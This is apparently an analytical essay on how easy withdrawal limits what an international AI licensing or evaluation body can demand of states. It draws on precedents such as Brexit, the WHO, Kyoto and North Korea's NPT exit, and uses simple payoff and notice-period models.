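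When Britain left, the EU lost one of its largest net contributors. The loss came gradually because Britain agreed to pay its share of earlier commitments, which the Treasury estimated at £35 billion to £39 billion. The European Medicines Agency had to move from London to Amsterdam. Otherwise the EU's work continued, and no other member has left. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) notes that public support for integration rose in other member countries as people watched Britain's difficulties.

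### The World Health Organization

The United States has so far paid much less for leaving the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The WHO says the United States left without paying about $260 million in dues.

The American departure hurt the World Health Organization (WHO) more than it hurt the United States. The United States had been its largest donor, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. By late 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff. Other rich countries were reducing foreign aid at the same time, so the American departure accounts for only part of the cuts. The remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%, which replaced some of the money. Argentina announced within weeks of the American decision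 that it would leave too.

Leaving the EU did much more harm than leaving the WHO, mainly because the EU can withhold its chief benefit from non-members. British exporters lost their old access to the single market as soon as Britain left it. But much of the WHO's work also helps non-members. If its staff help to contain an outbreak in central Africa, Americans are safer whether or not their government paid for the work. The WHO also publishes its advice on each season's flu vaccine, so American manufacturers can still read it.

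The United States may still suffer later from leaving the WHO. It no longer has a vote on the organization's rules or priorities, and it may hear about an outbreak later than it would have as a member. To replace some of what it lost, it has negotiated health agreements with individual countries, starting with Kenya in December 2025. The harm from slower warnings is difficult to measure until there is a serious epidemic.

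An AI evaluation body that published all its findings would resemble the WHO in this respect, because the United States could leave and still read the body's reports about Chinese models. A state would lose more by leaving a body that shared its test results only with members, but such a body would do less for the safety of non-members.

The American departure from the WHO may have helped the remaining members agree. In May 2025, while the United States was leaving, the WHO's members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that a binding treaty of such scope would have been possible with the United States taking part. But the agreement covers fewer people without the Americans, and it will bind only the states that ratify it. The members of an AI body could similarly agree on strict limits more easily after the United States left, but those limits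 would no longer apply to most of the leading developers.

### The list of 66

President Trump's plan to leave 66 international bodies, which he announced on 7 January 2026, was less sweeping than it sounds. By Good Authority's count, only six of the 66 are formal organisations with member states and a secretariat, out of about 90 to which the United States belongs. The six include the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. About half of the 66 are part of the United Nations, and the United States could not leave some of these, such as the United Nations University, because they have no member states. Most of the rest are forums, coalitions or funds.

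Six would still be a record, since the United States had never left more than two formal organisations in one year. It stayed in those where it has the most power, including the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes, and the UN itself, where it has a veto. This fits the idea that governments leave organisations when they lose little by leaving. It is also a reason to give the United States and China vetoes in an AI body, even though that would reduce the body's authority, because each would then lose something valuable by leaving.

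The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for a scientific panel on AI, was also on the list. A government that leaves such a panel can still read its reports.

It is too early to measure the effect on most of the 66. Many have waiting periods, during which the United States could reverse its decision. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect the main difficulty to be replacing American money, leadership and expertise.

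### Whether organisations survive

Most organisations survive the loss of a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and counted 136 as dead, meaning that they had fewer than three members, had held no full meeting for ten years or had closed their secretariats. On average, neither a single withdrawal nor several together made an organisation more likely to die.

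Founding members were an exception. By the model's estimate, an organisation was about five times as likely to die in the year after a founder left, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 20 times. Founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing. Several members left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War explains both the departures and the dissolution.

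The paper also reports that organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left, but this result is weaker than it looks. The model puts the risk of death at practically zero in the year after such an exit, apparently because no organisation died in any of those years. But only about 0.7% of organisations die in a typical year, so with about 100 such exits in the data, one would expect fewer than one death even if the exits had no effect.

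Of the fifty-one organisations that lost an economically powerful member, only five later ceased to exist. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011. None of these ceased to exist, and the United States later rejoined six.

The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left at the end of 1996. It cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany stayed because of these reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. Schmidt finds a similar pattern in treaties, where a state's withdrawal speeds up reform of the treaty it left but hinders reform elsewhere by damaging relations.

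Britain left UNIDO in 2012, and eight more countries, including Denmark, followed by 2017. Such chains are unusual, but they are more likely after a powerful state leaves. In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's model, the odds that a member would leave were about twenty times higher in the year after the organisation's largest economy left. Because so few states leave in an ordinary year, that is still only about one member in forty. Arias also considers a cascade unlikely in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow*, because public support for an agreement in other countries largely persists when the United States leaves it.

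In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra studied 150 organisations and found that secretariat size was the only significant predictor of whether they died. Those with large staffs coped better with outside pressure. A new AI body would presumably start with a small staff, so an early American departure would be especially dangerous.

Survival is also a low standard. UNIDO could continue on a smaller scale because each of its projects was useful without American participation. The International Bauxite Association is a closer parallel to an AI licensing body. Countries that mined bauxite, or aluminium ore, founded it in 1974 to coordinate their policies. Australia, which produced about 30% of the world's bauxite, announced its departure in 1991. The association had lost much of its money and market influence, and its members dissolved it later that decade. The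 United States' share of the world's AI compute is more than twice Australia's share of bauxite production at the time.

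## The argument that cheap exit caps what a body can demand

The bauxite association could not make Australia stay, and it could not control the market without Australia. A body that licenses frontier AI would have the same problem with the United States and China. The argument that this caps the body's demands has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A state can lawfully leave the body, and nobody can make it stay.
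2. A government leaves if it expects to be better off outside, after paying the costs of leaving.
3. Leaving would cost the leading AI states little.
4. Those states expect to do well outside, where they would follow no common rules.
5. The body cannot do its job without them.
6. Therefore the body cannot keep up any demand that costs a leading state more than a modest amount.

### The participation limit

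A member that stays gets the benefit of membership, b, minus the cost of whatever the body demands. A member that leaves gets its outside option, w, minus its exit cost, x. It stays as long as staying pays at least as much as leaving:

b − cost of the demand ≥ w − x

Rearranging this gives the participation limit, the most costly demand a member will accept before leaving becomes the better choice:

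participation limit = b + x − w

All quantities are in the same unit, such as billions of dollars or points on a government's own scale. The table applies the formula to two imaginary states.

| Case | Benefit (b) | Exit cost (x) | Outside option (w) | Participation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| State B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| State B after A has left | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| State A with a higher exit cost | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

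Suppose the body adopts a strict cap on training runs that lowers each member's payoff by 5. State A would get −1 by staying and 1 by leaving, so it leaves. State B would accept the cap if A followed it too, but much of B's benefit from membership comes from A's restraint. When A leaves, that benefit falls from 4 to 1. The largest reduction B will accept then drops to 4, so B leaves as well. A looser cap that lowered each payoff by 3 would have kept both.

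If A's exit cost were 4 instead of 2, its limit would be exactly 5. Assuming that a state stays when staying and leaving are equally good, A would stay and B would then have no reason to leave, so raising A's exit cost alone would have kept both states.

In practice, A's outside option depends on what B does next, though the example treats it as fixed. A might value its freedom at 3 only because it expects B to keep following the rules, and value an unrestricted race against B at 1. If A expects B to leave too within weeks, its limit is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, and it can accept the cap after all. The states most tempted to leave are therefore those that think the others will stay bound, or that expect to win an unrestricted race.

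### How well the premises hold

The legal premise is sound, since most treaties of this kind have an exit clause and no court can force a state to stay. But the participation limit applies only to burdens that a state can avoid by leaving. Suppose a treaty requires twelve months' notice and the body orders a six-month pause in a training run. A government that gives notice the same day is still legally bound for the whole pause. A permanent cap would bind that government only until its notice period ended. The body can therefore demand more for a few months than it can permanently, provided that members respect the notice period.

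The premise about how governments decide looks more doubtful. British voters chose to leave the European Union despite forecasts of a large economic loss, and about half of the states that leave an organisation later return, some because they regret leaving. The formula can allow for this if b, x and w are the values the government in office believes them to be, but then an election can change the limit. If a new government in state B valued its outside option at 4 instead of 1, B's limit would fall from 7 to 4, and a cap it would have accepted before would now make it leave. A cautious body would therefore keep its demands some way below the limit.

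The leading AI states would plausibly lose little by leaving, but nobody has measured this. Researchers have found that states lose little on average when they leave international bodies, but those findings come from states that chose to leave. The value of being outside the body is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how much a lead in AI turns out to be worth.

The last premise, that the body needs the leading states, holds for a licensing body. But if the United States left an evaluation body, that body could still test American models after their release, though probably with less access.

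Even if all five premises are true, they cap only how much a demand can burden a member, not how much good it can do. Developers already want to protect their models against theft, so a common security standard might burden their governments little and still prevent a catastrophe. The cap also applies to each state separately. In the example, a uniform rule can impose a burden of no more than 3, but the body could ask 3 of A and 7 of B if B would tolerate the difference.

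### Fines that a member can refuse to pay

If a body enforces its rules with fines, a member that is free to leave can do so instead of paying. A simple model with invented values, which an amateur published online in August 2026, helps to show how large this problem is. In the model, a developer can follow the rules, cheat in secret or stay outside, but the calculations are the same for a state.

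In the model, membership is worth 0.48 and following the rules costs 0.20. A cheat avoids that cost and gains a further 0.35, but spends 0.10 on hiding what it has done. The body punishes a cheat half the time, and mistakenly punishes an honest member 6% of the time. The smallest fine that makes honesty pay is:

minimum fine = (extra gain from cheating + cost of compliance − cost of hiding) ÷ (chance of punishing a cheat − chance of punishing an honest member)

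With the baseline values, that is 0.45 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.023. A fine above 4.667 would deter honest developers from joining, because they would be too afraid of being punished by mistake. The body seems to have a wide range of fines to choose from between those two figures.

The model has no option to leave after being fined, so we add one here. Suppose a member can expect one more period of honest membership, worth 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28, if it stays, and nothing outside. Leaving would lose it that 0.28 plus an exit cost x, so it will pay a fine of at most 0.28 + x. The body can therefore collect a fine of 1.023 only if x is at least about 0.74.

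If leaving is free, the body can collect no more than 0.28, just over a quarter of the fine it needs. An honest member could then expect about 0.26 and a cheat 0.59. Better detection reduces the necessary exit cost, as the table shows.

| Chance of punishing a cheat | Chance of punishing an honest member | Minimum fine | Exit cost needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 2.37 | 2.09 |
| 50% | 6% | 1.02 | 0.74 |
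| 75% | 6% | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Even perfect inspectors would not close the gap completely, but a longer future might. If the member expected four more periods worth 0.28 each, it would lose 1.12 by leaving (ignoring any discount for delay), so it would pay the baseline fine even with no exit cost. But a government that expects the AI race to be decided in the next year or two will give little weight to later benefits.

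The departing state may still owe the fine in law, since leaving does not cancel earlier obligations, but the fine is hard to collect. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrial countries' greenhouse-gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, had a penalty of this kind. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Barrett (2008) called this a "phantom" penalty, because the country also had to agree to its own limit for the next period and could insist on a generous one. Canada, whose emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target, avoided the penalty by withdrawing. It gave notice in December 2011 and was out of the protocol a year later.

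### Shallow treaties and deep ones

If states can escape punishment so easily, we would expect most treaties to require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that this is largely true. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and argued that states usually comply because most treaties require only "modest departures".

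They illustrated why deeper cooperation is harder to sustain with a model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut, but even a permanent return to high tariffs supports a cut of no more than 37.19%. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the pattern arises because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit as the cuts get deeper.

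In this model, cheating is a greater danger than lawful exit. Neither country would gain by announcing its exit, because the other would raise its tariffs at once and both would be worse off. Exit becomes a serious threat when the countries are unequal and one expects to win the contest that follows. Some American officials might see an AI treaty this way.

The arms control record partly supports Downs and colleagues. A 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels. SALT II, signed in 1979, let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, close to what both had planned anyway. But the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and a later treaty, START, cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union's collapse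 makes it hard to know what would have happened without these treaties. This reply is less convincing for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it collapsed. That treaty required a lot of both sides even though exit was easy, presumably because each government placed a high value on removing the other's missiles.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements, so members must find it worthwhile to join and comply. He examined two models. In the first, the number of members, the terms of the agreement and the behaviour of outsiders all affect one another. In the second, the same countries interact over repeated rounds and can use only punishments that they would not later agree to drop. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. This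 is less discouraging for frontier AI, which currently involves very few countries, but it will matter more as training gets cheaper and more countries can take part.

A body can try to escape the limit by lowering its demands, as the Kyoto negotiators did. When the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan worried that industries would move to countries without emissions limits, and they refused to join without generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. In terms of the earlier example, A had stayed out, B's limit had fallen, and the negotiators made the rule less demanding until B could accept it. Barrett concludes that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a substantial change in behaviour at the same time. Meeting one of these requirements tends to make another harder to meet.

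### Exit as insurance

The main objection to making an AI body as hard as possible to leave, which might seem to follow from this argument, is that states would then be afraid to join.

State A from the earlier example shows why. Before joining, it can take its outside option of 3 without an exit cost. Suppose it sees a one in four chance that the other members will vote for the cap costing 5, and expects any other rule to cost nothing. With an exit cost of 2, A can leave if the cap passes and end up with 1. Its expected payoff from joining is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 3.25, so it joins. With an exit cost of 4, A ends up with −1 if the cap passes, whether it stays or leaves. Its expected payoff from joining falls to 2.75, which is less than its outside option, so the higher exit cost keeps it from joining.

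In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer compares withdrawal clauses to an insurance policy. Because states can leave if a treaty turns out badly, more of them are willing to ratify it, and they may accept deeper commitments. But he says that states may also leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and that those that want to cooperate will invest less in a treaty their partners could soon abandon. A strict exit clause discourages states that were never serious about complying from joining.

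The insurance matters most to states that expect to be outvoted. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, models an organisation in which a powerful group can change the rules at the expense of the rest. Members with neither a veto nor a right to leave will put up with harm up to their benefit from membership plus their cost of leaving, minus what they would gain by leaving. This is a slightly different form of the participation limit. A free exit right removes the cost of leaving, so the powerful group can impose less harm on them.

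Weaker states can foresee all this, so they usually refuse to join without a veto or an exit right. The powerful group prefers to give them an exit right, because a veto would let them block any change the group wanted. But a state that would gain more by breaking away than it would lose by the act of leaving will join without either protection, since it can profit from leaving anyway. This could easily happen with an AI treaty, and its founders would then have good reason to resist a free exit right.

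Data on 264 organisations founded since the Second World War broadly fit the model.

| Voting rule | Organisations | Share with an exit clause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote each | 122 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 77% |

After allowing for subject matter and other differences, Daßler and colleagues estimate that organisations that can outvote a member have an almost 70% probability of having an exit clause, compared with 40% for those that need unanimity. They do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders settle both at once. They used an organisation's enforcement powers as a rough measure of the temptation to break away, and found no clear effect. The data therefore support the idea that exit rights substitute for vetoes better than they support the exception for states that could profit from leaving.

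States struck this kind of bargain when they negotiated the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Developing countries feared that weighted votes would favour rich ones, and they got majority voting and an exit clause. A rich state can also be the "weak" one in such a bargain. The United States might fear being outvoted in an AI body that decided by majority, and it might accept majority voting only if it could leave.

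Founders could also vary the terms of exit. Members of the International Criminal Court normally have to give a year's notice, and leaving does not end cases already under way. But a state that loses a vote on certain amendments to the court's statute can leave immediately. An AI treaty could likewise let members leave quickly when the majority tightens the limits and require long notice otherwise.

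Insurance is a good reason to let states leave, but it doesn't raise the participation limit. If the majority votes for the cap costing 5, state A will still leave. This may partly explain why Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from organisations with majority voting.

### Habit and legitimacy

Another objection is that governments follow rules from habit, because officials and courts expect it, or because they accept the body's right to decide, rather than constantly reassessing each treaty's value. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two leading legal scholars of this view, held that states rarely break treaties on purpose. They blamed most violations on vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, and social or economic changes outside anyone's control. They favored clearer procedures, technical help and more openness, and saw little use for punishment.

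Downs and colleagues answer that high compliance with treaties may be misleading, because governments choose which treaties to sign. Their analogy is a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%. A sceptical board member counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. The numbers are similar, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her own district's orchestras may be playing easier music.

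A more demanding treaty did lead to deliberate cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and Downs and colleagues describe it as both the most ambitious arms agreement of its time and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced, which neither vague wording nor a lack of means to comply can explain.

This does not rule out that legitimacy matters. Downs and colleagues admit that they cannot observe all the treaties governments might have signed, and a single naval treaty is weak evidence. A government that respects a body's judgment may well accept a burdensome decision that a purely selfish government would reject. In the formula, such respect adds to the benefit of staying.

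But respect for law does more to prevent cheating than withdrawal, because a state that leaves with proper notice has obeyed the law. *Exiting Treaties* suggests that the state's reputation for keeping its word may suffer little, although leaving an important organisation can do more lasting harm. If the US government hesitated to break an AI treaty, its lawyers could point out that it was free to leave instead.

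### Fear of catastrophe

Frontier AI might differ from tariffs and warships if every government came to believe that an unrestricted race could destroy its own country. Leaving would then be worth much less, so a body could demand more before members left.

To put rough numbers on this, suppose that state A expects to gain 6 by leaving and winning the race, but would lose 20 in a catastrophe. If p is the probability that its departure leads to the catastrophe, its outside option is:

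w = 6 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 6 − 26p

With a benefit of 4 and an exit cost of 2, A accepts the cap costing 5 if p is at least about 19%. If its advisers put the risk at 10%, its limit is 2.6 and it leaves, but if they put it at 20%, its limit is 5.2 and it stays. Two governments could read the same research, make slightly different estimates and reach opposite decisions.

Governments must also fear the race itself. A government that fears only its rivals' models has a reason to race if those rivals are not restrained. The hope for a strong AI body rests mainly on governments that think the race endangers everyone but would join it if others did.

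Ozone depletion harmed every country, and governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible. That precedent is encouraging, but Barrett notes that the harm was substantial and that substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap. Gradual climate change, by contrast, has winners as well as losers, and reducing emissions is expensive. AI currently looks more like climate change, because the danger is disputed and a state that slows down gives up money and military power. A serious accident could change that, though governments' estimates of the risk might fall again after a few years.

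### Threats to leave and independent findings

A member can benefit from the option to leave without using it. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States withdrew or threatened to withdraw from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, both of which stood to lose American money and support. According to *Exiting Treaties*, it did this to make them change, and it rejoined after they had.

The threat to leave can work even if nobody makes it. In the model of Daßler and colleagues, the powerful group knows how much the others will tolerate and never proposes more, so no member leaves or threatens to. An unused exit clause may therefore have had a considerable effect.

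This is a particular problem for an evaluation body, because its influence depends on people believing its reports. For example, scientists at such a body might serve fixed terms, publish by majority vote, and find that a new American model can help a novice make a pathogen. A blunt report would do the United States 4 units of harm through embarrassment and lost sales, which is above its participation limit of 3. A report with the same scores but a milder summary would do only 2. If the United States leaves, the scientists will lose early access to the world's most capable models. They might choose the milder summary in good faith, reasoning that they need to be able to test next year's model.

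They would have many ways to soften a finding without lying. They could call the result inconclusive, which is often defensible for a test on an AI model. They could ask for another round of tests and publish after the model's release, or choose an easier test from the start.

Suppose two of every ten models are dangerous, and the scientists can always tell which. If they report honestly, the eight models they clear are all safe. If they soften one of the two warnings, they clear nine models, one of which is dangerous. Readers cannot tell which one, so they must assume every cleared model has an 11% chance of being dangerous. If the scientists soften both warnings, readers learn nothing from a clean report, because the chance that a model is dangerous is 20% with or without it.

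None of this would show up in the body's rules, which a researcher would still score as having fixed terms, majority votes and no national veto. But a member that the body needs to keep has some control over it, whatever its rules. The same is true of a licensing body. Under Zürn and colleagues' formula, one with an independence of 0.8 and a bindingness of 0.5 has an authority of 0.63. If the fear of losing one member reduced its real independence to 0.2, its authority would be 0.32.

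A threat is useful only if others believe it. If everyone knew that the American limit was 3, a threat to leave over a report with a burden of 2 would be an obvious bluff. But outsiders can only guess how much a government values an unrestricted lead in AI. The United States could behave as if its limit were 1, and the scientists could not safely find out whether it was bluffing. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states often use withdrawal as a bargaining move, so the scientists would have reason to expect such pressure.

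The body could protect its scientists by requiring them to publish every score on a fixed date and in a fixed format. They would then have no wording to negotiate, and a threat over a single report would achieve little. A government facing a very bad result might still leave, and the next model would then go untested.

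## Leaving with capabilities gained inside

A state can improve its outside option while it is a member, which lowers its participation limit. A treaty that caps the training of new AI models may still let members run existing ones, which uses the same chips. A government could spend years lawfully building data centres, training staff and learning from other members, then leave and keep all of it. If this raised State A's outside option from 3 to 5, its participation limit would fall from 3 to 1, and A might leave over a rule it had long accepted.

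A state breaks out when, during or after withdrawal, it begins the activity that the agreement restricted. Breakout can be very quick if the state already has the equipment. The imaginary data centre in the first section, with 100,000 chips, needs 100 days for its planned training run, but it would pass 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues would ban training above that level. Their draft treaty would still let a member keep those chips in a monitored building and run existing models on them.

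No AI treaty of this kind exists, so no state has left one. The nearest precedent is the withdrawal of North Korea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which no other country has left.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons. Its state news agency, KCNA (2003), later said the country had joined to remove the American nuclear threat and solve its energy problems. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, the Soviet Union, which had trained North Korea's nuclear scientists, also pressed it to join. On the usual reading, the treaty lets members produce plutonium, which can fuel reactors or bombs, as long as they accept inspections and do not use it for weapons.

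North Korea used this freedom. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* recounts that North Korea began building a reactor at Yongbyon in 1979 and started operating it in 1986. Around 1987, when it was already a member of the treaty, it began building a plant that could separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. Its inspection agreement with the IAEA came into force only in April 1992, more than six years after it joined the treaty.

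Inspectors soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the nuclear waste they analysed, which suggested that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. They asked to visit two sites that seemed to store waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. On 12 March North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, during talks with the United States, the day before the notice would have ended.

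The dispute flared up again in May 1994, when North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from working out its history. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and the separation plant in return for new power reactors of a different type. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, which lasted eight years.

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The international consortium building the new reactors stopped its deliveries of fuel oil, and on 22 December North Korea began cutting the agency's seals. The inspectors left on 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty ten days later. It claimed in the announcement that it had "no intention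 to produce nuclear weapons" (KCNA, *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, 2003). North Korea reported its first nuclear test 45 months later, on 9 October 2006. It has now carried out six tests and probably has dozens of warheads, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

The inspections delayed North Korea, since it could not openly use the fuel at Yongbyon while the agency was watching. But it still had the fuel, the reactor and the separation plant when it left. It also removed the inspectors before announcing its withdrawal, so they could not use the notice period for a final check.

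### The dispute over the withdrawal

North Korea argued that its withdrawal took effect on 11 January 2003 because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. If it had to begin again, the notice ran until 10 April. In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the law professor Kirgis (2003) suggested that the treaty's wording might make notice a promise rather than a condition of leaving. North Korea could then have left at once, but it would have owed reparation to any state harmed by its early exit. Kirgis saw less room to challenge North Korea's reasons for leaving, because each party judges its own supreme interests.

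The date mattered because North Korea's inspection agreement lasted only as long as its membership of the treaty. An AI treaty could easily repeat this mistake by ending inspectors' rights when a state leaves, which is when the other members most need to know what that state is doing.

The notice period was also meant to give the Security Council time to act. Bunn and Rhinelander explain that the negotiators copied most of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests, but added a duty to notify the Council and describe the extraordinary events behind the decision. Brazil complained that this would limit the right to leave, and the Soviet delegate agreed. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council can delay or forbid a withdrawal that threatens international peace.

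They may be right about the law, but the Council needs the agreement of its five permanent members. In 1993 China opposed a binding demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, and the Council only called on it to admit inspectors. In 2003 the Council did nothing before the withdrawal took effect. On 10 April, the later date for the withdrawal, China and Russia blocked even an American-backed statement, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

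Governments have still not settled North Korea's status under the treaty. NTI, an American group that studies nuclear threats, describes 10 April 2003 as the generally accepted date of exit. The IAEA says that neither the treaty's members nor the Security Council has issued an agreed statement on the matter. In 2009 the Council demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal" (*Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*), wording that leaves open whether the withdrawal had taken effect.

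The legal argument over when North Korea left made little practical difference. Even if the later date is right, it left three and a half years before its first nuclear test. Other governments had plenty of time to respond, but they could not agree on what to do.

### Making leavers give things back

North Korea's exit led other governments to propose rules for what a departing state may keep. At a treaty meeting in 2004, France suggested that the Security Council could prohibit a departing state from using nuclear materials, facilities or technology it had acquired from others as a member. The state would have to return them to the suppliers. Germany proposed that everything a state obtained because of its membership should stay under inspection forever. It also wanted to deny the right of withdrawal to any state already breaking the treaty, as North Korea was.

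The Security Council adopted a milder version in September 2009. Resolution 1887, reproduced in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress* (2009), encourages exporting countries to write a right to have equipment returned into their contracts. It also urges them to require that inspections of the equipment continue if the buyer ends its inspection agreement. The Council promised to discuss any future withdrawal notice "without delay", but did not commit to anything more.

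Suppliers could have reclaimed little from North Korea under a right of return. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that its reactor was a copy of a British one whose design was public, and that the uranium probably came mostly from its own mines. Much of the Soviet help had arrived before North Korea joined the treaty. Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities proposed a broader rule, under which a state that left could not make weapons with any material or production plant it had acquired while a member. That rule would have covered the separation plant, even though North Korea built it itself.

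The treaty's members have not agreed on a common response to withdrawal, and their last three review conferences, most recently in May 2026, ended without a final document. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames the latest failure on a deadlock over Iran. By the end of that conference, the draft no longer expressed concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

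A right of return might work better for AI chips than it would have for North Korea's reactor, because most countries have to import the chips. But it would be lopsided between the two countries that matter most, because China would have to send American-designed chips back to its rival while the United States would have very little to return to China. Neither country could return what its engineers had learned. A trained model is a computer file, so a departing country could give the body one copy and keep another.

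### Four months' notice or twelve

Two recent AI proposals set different notice periods for withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, while Scher and colleagues require twelve.

Finke imagines a cap on training compute that the NATO countries and China have accepted. A non-party, meaning a state outside the agreement, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, by Epoch AI's figures, so Finke sets the notice period at four months. (The fastest plan for a much larger, gigawatt-scale centre is twelve months.)

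On this reasoning, four months is a maximum. A shorter notice period would protect members better against an outsider, because it would free them sooner. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

The timing does not have to be exact. If members noticed the construction two months late, they would still be bound when the outsider finished building. But the outsider would then have to train its model, which could take months more, and that model would only match those the members were allowed to train. If members could track chip sales reliably, they would have earlier warning and could probably accept a longer notice period.

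Scher and colleagues are more worried that the state that leaves would race to build superintelligence and that others would follow. The state must help certify that it cannot build dangerous AI. It must also use its twelve months' notice to move every cluster of more than sixteen H100 chips, or the equivalent, to a place outside its territory that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable the chips. The same applies to advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find a precedent for these terms.

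A simple calculation shows how much difference the chips make. Call the time a leaver needs after its exit to train a prohibited model its breakout time. If it respects the notice period, the others' margin is:

margin = notice period + breakout time − time the others need to respond

Suppose the other members need ten months to respond, whether by restarting their own training or by organising sanctions. A state that keeps its chips needs three months to train the model. A state that has given them up needs another twelve months first to build and equip a new data centre.

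| What the leaver keeps | Notice | Breakout time | Margin for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chips and data centres | 4 months | 3 months | 3 months too late |
| Its chips and data centres | 12 months | 3 months | 5 months to spare |
| Neither | 4 months | 15 months | 9 months to spare |
| Neither | None | 15 months | 5 months to spare |

If the state really gives up its chips, the others have enough time even without notice. The twelve months are useful mainly for removing the chips and checking for hidden ones. If the state keeps its chips, Finke's four months are too short in this example, though they might be ideal against an outsider.

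### How far AI could advance during the notice

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. If that length doubles every four months, as several 2026 estimates have it, then:

growth during notice = 2^(notice period ÷ doubling time)

At one doubling every four months, if the best models can handle an eight-hour task when a state gives notice, they could handle a 16-hour task after four months and a 64-hour task after twelve. That eightfold rise in task length could easily be the difference between a model that helps with AI research and one that does much of it, though it does not mean eight times the danger.

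These rates come from companies training without a cap, so they apply mainly to outsiders. A departing member that respects its notice period should not be training prohibited models during those twelve months. The long notice period therefore does little harm if the departing member is the only threat, but a lot if an outsider is advancing quickly.

Suppose an outsider is seven months behind the members, which is about how far Chinese models have trailed American ones, according to an estimate Finke cites. Suppose the cap stops the members' progress completely while the outsider continues at its usual rate. With four months' notice, the members can resume while they are still three months ahead. With twelve months' notice, the outsider catches up after seven months and is five months ahead by the time the members can resume. This example exaggerates the loss, because a compute cap would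 not prevent every improvement in data and algorithms.

A treaty could combine the two periods. Members might be allowed to leave after four months if a non-party was building a data centre large enough to reach the cap, and otherwise have to wait twelve months and surrender their chips. Somebody would have to confirm that the non-party was building one, or members could falsely claim it to leave early. If that decision required consensus between the United States and China, each could hold the other to the longer period by withholding its agreement.

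### Whether a leaver would help disarm itself

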